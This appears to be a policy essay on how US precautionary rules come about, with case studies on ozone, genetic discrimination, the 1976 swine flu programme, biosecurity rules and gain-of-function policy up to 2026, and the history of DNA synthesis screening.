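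Benedick has the stronger argument on the science, but his account can't rule out that the hole alarmed politicians who didn't understand the models. The spray-can ban came seven years before the hole was discovered and the Vienna Convention two months before, so the hole explains neither. When governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFCs, the cause of the hole was still uncertain. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, after the signing, and governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty, as Benedick has also written, and agreed to phase CFCs out. The hole was probably a warning that made a treaty already under negotiation stronger and easier to sign.

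Although the United States took a leading role, its agencies argued intensely over its position in 1986 and 1987, as declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show. Newspapers reported that the interior secretary preferred to recommend hats and sunglasses. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* cites an estimate that by 2100 the treaty will have prevented 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths in the United States, though such figures depend on how much CFC use would otherwise have grown.

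### Genetic discrimination

In 1994 researchers identified a gene whose mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. A woman could soon take a test for it, and an insurer or employer who saw the result might reject her while she was still healthy. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill to prevent such discrimination in 1995. Slaughter (2006) argued in *Genetic Testing and Discrimination* that the problem concerned everyone, because everyone carries some potentially lethal genes.

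The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which became law on 21 May 2008, bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (Slaughter, 2013) is the sponsor's account of the 13 years it took to pass the law.

The voting record suggests that a few people with control over the schedule caused the delay, since Congress was aware of the issue and almost nobody would vote against the bill. The Senate passed one version 95 to 0 in 2003 and another 98 to 0 in 2005. Business groups opposed the bill, partly because they feared lawsuits, and the House leadership never brought it to a vote. The main obstacle was removed when Democrats won the House in November 2006, and the House passed the bill 420 to 3 the following April. One senator then held it up for about a year before the Senate passed it, again without opposition.

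There were some victims of genetic discrimination, but few were documented. In 1998 a federal appeals court revived a suit by workers at a government laboratory in California, which had tested Black employees for the sickle-cell trait without telling them. In 2001 a railway company settled a federal case after it had secretly run genetic tests on employees who complained of carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist condition. Discover's *Genetic Discrimination Finally Outlawed* therefore went slightly too far in 2008 when it reported that no court had yet heard a claim of genetic discrimination, though campaigners said they had documented hundreds of incidents. Few cases got prominent coverage, according to pgEd, a genetics education project.

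Supporters relied more on people's fear of genetic discrimination than on actual cases of it. People who avoided tests or refused to join studies because they worried about their insurance were losing out even if no insurer ever misused a result. Patients and geneticists could both describe this to Congress, and *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*, from the geneticists' professional society ASHG, credits them and lawmakers with keeping the campaign going. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* treats both the fear and the few actual incidents as reasons for the law.

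It's hard to tell whether the law has done much. By January 2020 nobody had won a suit accusing an employer of genetic discrimination, and the federal enforcement agency had filed only 12 cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020). The law may have deterred employers, or they may never have had much interest in genetic information. Anticipatory rules are often hard to judge in this way, because when no harm occurs, supporters can say the rule worked and critics can say it wasn't needed. The law also doesn't cover life or disability insurance, where companies have more to gain from knowing a customer's genes.

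### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976, Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight march and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified his virus as swine flu, which resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. Investigators eventually found 13 sick men and signs that several hundred recruits had caught the virus from one another, but no spread outside the base.

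Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, studied what happened next in their book *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). The opening chapter, *The New Flu*, explains why specialists were worried. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies, and many experts believed that pandemics came about every 11 years, which made the next one due around 1979. Neustadt and Fineberg say this belief rested "on rather scanty evidence". Future dangers are usually hard to picture, but people remembered 1918, and NBC showed photographs of people in masks.

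On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisers recommended immunising everyone. They had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the next season's supply. Farmers usually slaughtered their roosters at that point, and if they did, production could not restart for months. On 24 March President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the entire population, later explaining that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". Congress approved about $135 million with little debate.

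Manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government took over their liability for side effects, and Congress hesitated. In early August a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests had ruled out flu by 4 August, but Congress still passed the liability law the following week. Even this very anticipatory programme got past a veto point with the help of an unrelated disaster.

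Vaccinations began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), by Sencer (a former director of the CDC) and Millar. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The syndrome appeared in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. The usual later estimate is about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid out $83 million, according to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner.

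The decision looks foolish mainly because the pandemic failed to appear. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a loss that large, a $137 million programme would pay for itself whenever the chance of a pandemic was above this:

$$\frac{137}{0.5 \times 3{,}900} \approx 7\%$$

Adding the $83 million in compensation raises the threshold to about 11%. The advisers had concluded only that a pandemic was possible, but a 7% or 11% chance would not have seemed far-fetched to people who expected a pandemic within three years.

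However, this compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and one adviser suggested a third option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared somewhere else. The roosters made production urgent but didn't affect when injections should start. Sencer replied that flu would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. In 1957, clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. His objection was serious, but it weakened with each month that nobody outside Fort Dix fell ill.

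Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticisms were that specialists had been overconfident in theories based on little evidence, that they had led the government to decide more in March than it needed to, and that nobody had planned how to reconsider if the virus failed to spread. The officials had also neglected how a failure would hurt their agency's credibility.

In February 1977 the new health secretary dismissed Sencer. The same secretary commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's study and, the following year, received the telegram about recombinant DNA. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination. Sencer lost his job over a precaution that most experts had supported, which is a discouraging lesson for cautious officials. He and Millar still maintained in 2006 that overreacting is better than underreacting when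 lives are at stake. But the government also seems to have learned something more useful, because when a new flu of swine origin did spread around the world in 2009, it paid for vaccine first and decided later whether to use it.

### How common false alarms are

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. They searched the work of critics who complain about overregulation and collected 88 alleged examples. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there. Counting the cases in their list gives these totals:

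| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the real false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a crop disease that led the government to have farmers plant too much corn in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

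The figure of four false alarms out of 88 cases depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. The researchers don't count a regulated product as a false alarm until scientists are fairly confident that it is harmless, which they may never be. If all 32 uncertain cases involved regulation and turned out to be harmless, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% to 41%. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to the original version of the study, Cox (2007) also objects that the researchers sometimes called a risk real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance because scientists didn't know of a safe level of exposure.

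Most of the 88 cases also came from a handful of books, so neither percentage measures how often precautionary rules go wrong. Measuring that would require a list of all such rules, including the ones nobody complained about. The 88 cases don't include laboratory work with recombinant DNA, even though many of the scientists who asked for the Guidelines soon decided that their fears had been exaggerated. The definition also excludes rules that address a real but tiny risk at enormous cost, the kind many critics of regulation have in mind.

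Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can correct false alarms quickly. That was true of swine flu but not of saccharin. Congress required a warning label on saccharin in 1977, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. The way it caused cancer in rats turned out not to apply to people, but the requirement wasn't removed until 2000. Their study shows that many famous "scares" were about real dangers, but it is weak evidence that mistaken precaution is rare.

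### Whether Europe acts earlier

Americans who want earlier regulation often point to Europe. The political scientist David Vogel argues in The Regulatory Review that American rules on health, safety and the environment, such as those for pesticides, new drugs and car emissions, were generally stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990. Since about 1990, he says, the European Union's rules have more often been stricter. A Scholars Strategy Network brief on the change cites growing hostility to regulation among Republicans and American procedures that increasingly demand strong scientific proof of harm. Vogel's longer essay for a French institute also lists regulatory failures among the causes of Europe's shift, so Europe's caution may itself be partly a reaction to things going wrong.

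Well-known examples can mislead, because people remember the disputes in which Europe or the United States was much stricter. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, therefore drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 distinct risks they found in 403 published lists. Two researchers judged which side had the stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie or if they couldn't tell.

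This scoring system gives credit for acting early. If Europe regulated a chemical in 1980 and the United States matched it in 1995, Europe would get 15 points for the years it was ahead, the other 20 years would be ties, and the average over all 35 years would be 0.43. The researchers also gave more weight to the scores they were more certain of.

The average over all 100 risks was 0.04 with those weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. The balance shifted slightly towards Europe after about 1990, equivalent to 3% to 6% of the risks moving from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The two sides were equally strict throughout on 33 risks, but for 12 of those the researchers had found no rules at all.

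So Vogel may be right about the direction of change, though it looks small. The two findings are easier to reconcile if Europe became stricter mainly on large and controversial risks, because Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk the same weight. They acknowledge that their method would miss such a pattern. They also scored rules as written, regardless of enforcement, and counted a slightly stricter rule the same as a much stricter one. The American team had trouble finding older European rules, which could have made the United States look relatively strict in the early years. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) summarises a later book from the same project, which concluded that each side is precautionary about some risks and relaxed about others.

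The researchers didn't record when people first became aware of each risk or when it first did harm, a limitation that matters more for the claim that American policy is crisis-driven. Two governments that both waited for a disaster would get the same score as two that both acted in advance. The result counts against the idea that the United States was much more reactive than Europe before 2005, but it can't show that either was good at anticipating harm.

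### What the early cases have in common

In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, DeLeo uses the term "anticipatory problem" for a danger that people know about only as a projection. His American cases are nanotechnology, pandemic flu and global warming. People argue about what might happen and how bad it would be, with no victims as evidence to settle the argument. According to Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo complains that the public expects officials to head off threats while legislators deny those officials the money and means to do so.

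That complaint helps explain why some of the early measures came so much faster than others:

| Measure | First credible warning | Route | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | July 1974, scientists' letter | Funding condition | June 1976 | At once for NIH grants |
| Ban on CFC sprays | June 1974, ozone hypothesis | Rules under existing statutes | March 1978 | From October 1978 |
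| Montreal Protocol | June 1974, ozone hypothesis | Treaty | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Genetic discrimination law | 1994, breast cancer gene | New statute | May 2008 | 2009 |

Officials acted within four years when they already had the money or legal authority they needed. The treaty and the new statute each took more than 13 years, although both eventually had overwhelming support.

In each case, someone trustworthy could also say exactly what the danger was. Berg's group named particular experiments, and Molina and Rowland named a family of gases and estimated how many cancers could result. Legislators could picture a woman losing her insurance over a test result. These specifics partly substituted for a disaster by giving officials a definite thing to restrict and a reason they could explain to voters.

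The restrictions also placed a fairly light burden on the people who had to obey them. Biologists asked for their own rules, spray-can makers had other propellants, and few insurers or employers had come to rely on genetic tests. Acting early can itself keep the burden light, since an industry fights less hard for a practice it hasn't yet built a business on. By contrast, the United States accepted limits on CFCs in refrigerators only when substitutes were expected soon, although the same scientific theory applied to refrigerators and spray cans.

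Efforts to limit global warming lack this last advantage. Scientists have given specific warnings for decades, but cutting emissions is expensive for some of the country's largest industries. A bill to cap them passed the House in 2009 but did not pass the Senate.

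## How biosecurity rules were made

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 covered genetic engineering, but natural pathogens got less attention. Until 1996, no federal rule required anyone to report sending a dangerous microbe to someone else. The government has since made rules about who may hold such microbes and what scientists may do with them, mostly after incidents ranging from murder to a pair of scientific papers.

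### Plague and anthrax in the mail

In the spring of 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio white supremacist, ordered freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository that supplies microbes to researchers. A telephone operator at the repository alerted the authorities, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*, and police seized the bacteria before anyone revived them. A state health spokesman called the immediate threat to the public "probably minimal". Prosecutors first charged Harris with receiving stolen property. The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported that he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, got 18 months' probation and was ordered to stop saying he worked for the CIA.

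Harris's plague order was at most a near miss, but Congress was already working on a terrorism bill because of the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people a few weeks before his arrest. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, an official history, says the order led to section 511 of the resulting Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. From 15 April 1997, anyone who wanted to send or receive a "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin on the government's list, had to register with the CDC. The rule applied to private companies and individuals as well as universities, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances*.

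The rule had an obvious gap because it covered transfers of dangerous pathogens but not possession. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any didn't need to tell anyone. Fred Upton, who chaired the subcommittee, warned of "inadequate controls on who can possess these deadly agents" at a U.S. House hearing during the Congress of 1999–2000, but Congress did not close the gap.

In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Within weeks the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research, punishable under the U.S. Code by up to ten years in prison. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then closed the gap that Upton had described. Its rules took effect in February 2003, though the Agriculture Department published its final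 version only two years later, in APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act* (2005).

The select agent rules allow a person to work with a listed agent only after passing a government check, and only in a registered facility. Wolinetz, who has held senior posts at the NIH and the White House, told a Senate committee that these rules are the only actual regulation in the American biosecurity framework (*Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, 2024). Everything else she described is guidance or policy that mostly works through federal funding.

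Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, was one of the first people charged under the new possession law. He had kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue after his professor told him to clear out a freezer. Prosecutors charged him in July 2002, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003), although the samples posed no direct threat to health.

The rules were also a poorer fit for the crime that prompted them than they seemed. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt that he did it. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider in a government laboratory, and registration would have done little to stop him, though it would have been a better defense against Harris. After the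 Ivins case, a 2010 executive order led to stricter checks on people who work with the most dangerous agents, now known as Tier 1 agents.

### The bird flu papers

The anthrax letters also made people nervous about what scientists published. One worry was an experiment that had made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, more deadly. In 2004 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, produced a report known as the Fink report. It listed types of experiment that deserved extra review because someone could misuse the results. This was foresight, at least in the sense that nobody had yet used published research of this kind to hurt anyone. The government set up an advisory board in 2005, which proposed a system of oversight in 2007.

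The government did not adopt it for five years. Wolinetz says the hardest part was agreeing on a definition of dual-use research of concern. A broad definition would catch too many harmless studies, and a narrow one would miss dangerous ones.

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The advisory board recommended against publishing the teams' papers, its first such recommendation, but later changed its mind. Flu researchers voluntarily halted such work for about a year. In March 2012, while the papers were still unpublished, the government adopted its first dual-use policy, based largely on the board's 2007 proposal.

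The policy settled the argument about definitions by listing 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. Research counted only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment. At first, federal funding agencies had to look for this research. A second policy, in September 2014, made scientists and universities responsible too. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, federally funded scientists working with any of the 15 agents had to alert their institutions to potential dual-use problems. NIH applied the second policy through the terms of its grants from 2015.

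Neither policy prohibited anything. Wolinetz thinks the review was still useful because it made researchers consider what they were about to do. But it also encouraged what she calls "checkbox compliance", since it covered only fifteen pathogens and anyone working on a different one could ignore it.

### The accidents of 2014

In the summer of 2014, CDC staff may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax that they thought they had killed. Workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The CDC then disclosed that it had accidentally contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill in any of these near misses.

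That October the government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, those that might make influenza or the SARS or MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. This was an odd response to the accidents, because none of them involved an enhanced virus. Better inventories and more reliable ways of killing bacteria would have addressed the accidents more directly. But critics had objected to gain-of-function work since the ferret studies, and the accidents made it much harder to argue that a good laboratory would never let a pathogen escape. In Kingdon's terms, the funding pause was an existing solution attached to a new problem.

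The pause also stopped studies that few people had meant to stop, including early work on giving mice MERS to test treatments. Officials let some of this work continue under an exemption.

Deciding what should replace the pause took three years. The advisory board held six public meetings, the National Academies held two symposia, and a contractor wrote an 1,100-page analysis of risks and benefits. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and that December the health department adopted a framework and lifted the pause. Under the framework, a panel of government experts would review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department decided whether to fund it. The review was secret because grant applications are confidential. Critics complained about the secrecy in 2019, and the advisory board began examining it in January 2020.

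Wolinetz says that although each of these policies was a reaction to a threat, "none of them were assembled in haste". Most of the delay in the steamboat, drug and oil-spill laws came before a disaster, and Congress then acted fairly quickly. With the biosecurity policies, much of the delay came after the trigger, because a crisis can't shorten the work of deciding carefully what to do. Experts had a draft ready for the bird flu papers in 2011, and a policy followed within months. In 2014 they hadn't agreed on what gain-of-function rules should cover, so the alarm led to a pause and a long discussion.

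### From the 2024 policy to Executive Order 14292

When Covid-19 arrived, the advisory board put its review aside so members could work on the pandemic, as Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the *New York Times*. The pandemic also exposed a flaw in the existing framework, which focused on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect. Covid kills a small share but infects so many people that it caused a global disaster. The board proposed reviewing less lethal pathogens as well (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

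In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen policies into one that covered many more agents. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded bat virus research in Wuhan, but noted that the new rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Congress had also used a spending law to request an update. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). COGR, an association of research universities, complained of "substantial new burdens".

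The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, and the NIH dropped the policy before using it. One part of the order dealt with DNA synthesis screening. Another, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), paused federally funded work that met a broad definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. In June the NIH announced in a second *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end such projects in countries of concern, or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, 40 projects were suspended in 2025. About half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

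*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all the dual-use and gain-of-function policies issued since 2012. Those policies mostly required extra review, whereas the new one bans federal funding for some research. It was due in early September 2025, but the White House approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent spread more easily, making a vaccine less effective and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bans creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. A project that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes goes to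 a new independent review body, which advises the funding agency on whether the ban applies.

A scientist might want to breed drug-resistant tuberculosis to test a new antibiotic. Resistance to treatment is on the list of outcomes, so whether the government can fund the work depends on how much harm the strain could do outside the laboratory. Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh the possible benefit of a new drug, which may or may not change the answer. Sensible reviewers could disagree. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the possible interpretations "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology went further, arguing in a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down such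 broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which they answer no. Violators can lose current grants and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science funding.

Much of this system may not be operating yet. Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for universities, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days (until mid-January 2027). NIH did not appear to have published any guidance by early December. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said suspended projects would stay suspended until the guidance and the review body were in place. The order stopped research within weeks, but a year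 and a half later the government still seemed unable to tell many of the scientists whether they could start again.

### Crimes led to statutes, research scares to grant conditions

| Trigger | Type | What followed | Route | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's plague order, 1995 | Near miss | Transfer rules, 1997 | Statute and rulemaking | Anyone sending or receiving a listed agent |
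| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Attack | Possession rules, 2003 | Statute and rulemaking | Anyone holding a listed agent |
| Fink report, 2004, then H5N1 papers, 2011 | Foresight, then publication | Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Funding conditions | Federal funders, then the institutions they fund |
| Federal laboratory lapses, 2014 | Accidents and near misses | Funding pause, 2014, and review framework, 2017 | Funding decisions | Applicants for health department grants |
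| Covid-19, 2020 | Pandemic of disputed origin | 2024 policy, replaced before it took effect | Funding conditions | Institutions with federal research money |
| New administration, 2025, with Covid-19 in the background | Change of president | Order 14292 and the July 2026 policy | Executive order and funding conditions | Institutions with federal life-science money |

Two statutes are too few to establish a pattern, but there are sensible reasons for this one. Harris and whoever sent the anthrax letters weren't seeking grants, so the government could restrain people like them only through criminal law and registration requirements, which need an act of Congress. The scientists behind the bird flu studies depended on NIH money, and officials could change the terms of that money without a vote in Congress. Research lobbies also found grant conditions easier to accept than criminal penalties.

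Most universities treat grant conditions as law because they can lose funding for unrelated work if they break one. The July 2026 policy also requires institutions that receive federal life-science money to look for risky projects funded by other sources and report them every year.

But a company or institute that takes no federal money can legally do the same experiment if it follows other laws, such as the select agent rules. The policy only "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar oversight, though failing to do so may count against it if it ever applies for federal funding. Stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new statute, according to a footnote in the policy. In 2022 Boston University officials used the exception to argue that a contested study fell outside the rules because the government hadn't funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's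 *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the oldest of these conditions, its 1976 Guidelines, with a policy on all biohazards, including natural pathogens that cause human disease (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would still be a condition of NIH awards (NIH comparison, 2026).

### Why a pandemic changed so little

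Covid-19 fits poorly with the idea that disasters produce rules. Five deaths from anthrax led to a major statute in under nine months. Covid killed more than a million Americans, but six years later Congress had passed no comparable law on laboratories. The 2024 policy came four years after the pandemic began and never went into operation.

The most obvious explanation is that people disagreed about what had caused the pandemic. The anthrax spores had clearly come from a laboratory. Covid may have come from a laboratory in Wuhan or from infected animals, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Laboratory rules would not stop the next virus from an animal market. But even a one in ten chance that a laboratory accident had killed a million Americans would be a much stronger reason for better safety rules than the lapses of 2014. In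 practice, the debate over the virus's origin became a dispute about blame, and supporting tighter rules could look like taking a side.

The main bill on high-risk research had support in both parties, although partisanship was intense. The Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, would create an independent board to approve federal funding for such research. A Senate committee approved it 8 to 1 in the previous Congress, but it never got a floor vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The committee approved it again in July 2025, by 11 to 2. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it in February 2026. The delay looks more like the familiar shortage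 of floor time than a party dispute. Partisanship may better explain why the policy was unstable. Both administrations wanted tighter rules, but the second threw out the first one's version a day before it took effect.

By 2022 many voters and politicians wanted to stop thinking about Covid, but it's difficult to show that this fatigue stopped any particular measure. There is better evidence that the pandemic overloaded the people who would have written the rules. The advisory board stopped its review because its members were needed elsewhere. A biological disaster is especially likely to cause this problem, since the same small group of specialists has to fight the outbreak and advise on preventing the next one.

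The dispute over Covid's origin probably mattered most, and overload probably explains some of the early delay. The largest change came in 2025, after a new president took office, which fits Kingdon's point that elections can also open policy windows. Covid seems to have kept the issue alive until someone with the power to act wanted to use it. The July 2026 ban is a large change on paper, but the record is discouraging for anyone who expects a biological catastrophe to produce a strong law soon afterwards.

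### Whether the rules fit the next danger

The select agent rules cover nearly 70 pathogens and toxins. A list makes it clear who must comply, because a laboratory can tell whether it has anthrax. The rules also cover some genetic material, such as DNA that can produce a listed virus. But a list can include only dangers that someone has already recognised, and a new sequence that makes a harmful protein may not resemble anything on it. Adding an item also takes a rulemaking. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology considers lists a poor tool for new or badly understood risks, and notes that calls since 2015 to rethink the select agent programme haven't produced the changes needed.

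Wolinetz points out that few laboratories can meet the heavy security requirements for listed agents, so adding a common virus to the list could shut down much of the research on vaccines against it.

The July 2026 policy defines risk instead of naming organisms, so in principle it covers a pathogen that nobody has seen before. This approach also makes the policy vague, which Lipsitch and others have complained about. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, so the rules that bind everybody still depend on a list, and the more flexible standard applies mainly to people who receive federal money.

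Some critics argue that the response to the 2001 attacks created new risks. The government spent billions of dollars on defenses against bioterrorism, including new high-containment laboratories and more people to work in them. GAO warned in 2009 that more such laboratories meant more risk overall, and that no agency was responsible for knowing how many there were. If the FBI was right that Ivins, who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters, then the government responded by giving more people the kind of access he had used.

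The argument has some merit, but it leaves out what the laboratories produced, such as vaccines and treatments. Wolinetz says there is very little evidence of a pathogen ever escaping from a laboratory and starting an outbreak. But the origin of Covid is still disputed, and the accidents of 2014 showed that well-funded federal laboratories make basic mistakes. Whether the spending made the country safer depends on how likely another attack was, which nobody knew in 2001 or knows now.

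Little of the new research policy concerns AI. The policy covers scientists who use software to design a pathogen and then propose to make it. It does not prohibit designing one only on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in computer-only design.

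## DNA synthesis screening as a test of the claim

Making a pathogen that exists only on a computer usually takes synthetic DNA. The think tank IFP calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" on the way to a biological attack, because almost every method of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it. Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

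DNA synthesis screening is a good test of the complaint about crisis-driven policy because most of the usual obstacles are missing. Scientists named the danger more than twenty years ago. Screening software is cheap or free, the larger companies want a law, and the last two administrations, one from each party, tried to require screening. Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with synthetic DNA. If even this measure can't pass without a disaster, the complaint looks strong. The blogger quintic draws that conclusion in *Why aren't we mandating nucleic acid screening yet?* and calls the delay a bad sign for costlier AI rules. But a bill can also get stuck after everyone has noticed the problem, so the lack of a disaster may not be what is holding this one up.

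### How a supplier checks an order

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, and the company builds the molecule. A company that screens orders first compares the sequence with databases of known sequences, one stretch at a time. Under the 2024 federal framework, each stretch was 200 letters (nucleotides) long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If the closest match to a stretch belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. It makes an exception if an identical stretch also occurs in an unregulated organism, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.

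The software also works out which proteins the DNA could encode. Cells read DNA three letters at a time and can start at any of three positions on either of its two strands, so there are six possible translations to check. Checking shorter stretches catches smaller pieces of a dangerous genome but raises more false alarms, because a short harmless sequence is more likely to resemble a dangerous one by chance.

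Customer screening starts with confirming the buyer's identity. Staff look for red flags, such as a job title that doesn't fit the proposed research or an odd delivery arrangement. When the software flags a sequence, an expert asks what it is for. A vaccine laboratory has good reason to order genes from a dangerous virus, so the answer is often reassuring. If it isn't, the company can refuse the order and contact the FBI.

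Screening is expensive mainly because it requires experts. Epstein and colleagues explain that the price of synthetic DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of expert staff, so screening takes up a growing share of the cost of filling an order. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed to drop the human reviewers and check orders automatically against a list of worrying sequences that would be kept up to date. Critics said this would be less effective than what many companies already did, and the two firms gave up the idea within months.

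### From synthetic polio to voluntary guidance

In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus using its published sequence and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they did the work to warn that terrorists could make biological weapons without a sample of the natural virus.

Congress responded to a version of this danger surprisingly early. A section of the intelligence reform law of December 2004 made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Building smallpox from synthetic DNA was very difficult at the time, so Congress was acting in anticipation. The section was badly drafted. It covered any virus with at least 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order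 could make them accomplices to a serious felony. The section didn't need its own floor time because it was a small part of a large law that Congress wanted because of the attacks of September 2001.

Screening began with the companies that make synthetic DNA. Blue Heron tried screening software after the anthrax letters, and in 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that suppliers check every order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which was harmless by itself. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened.

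In December 2006 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and said federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because it was easier to update and didn't require a new enforcement body. The health department published the final guidance in October 2010.

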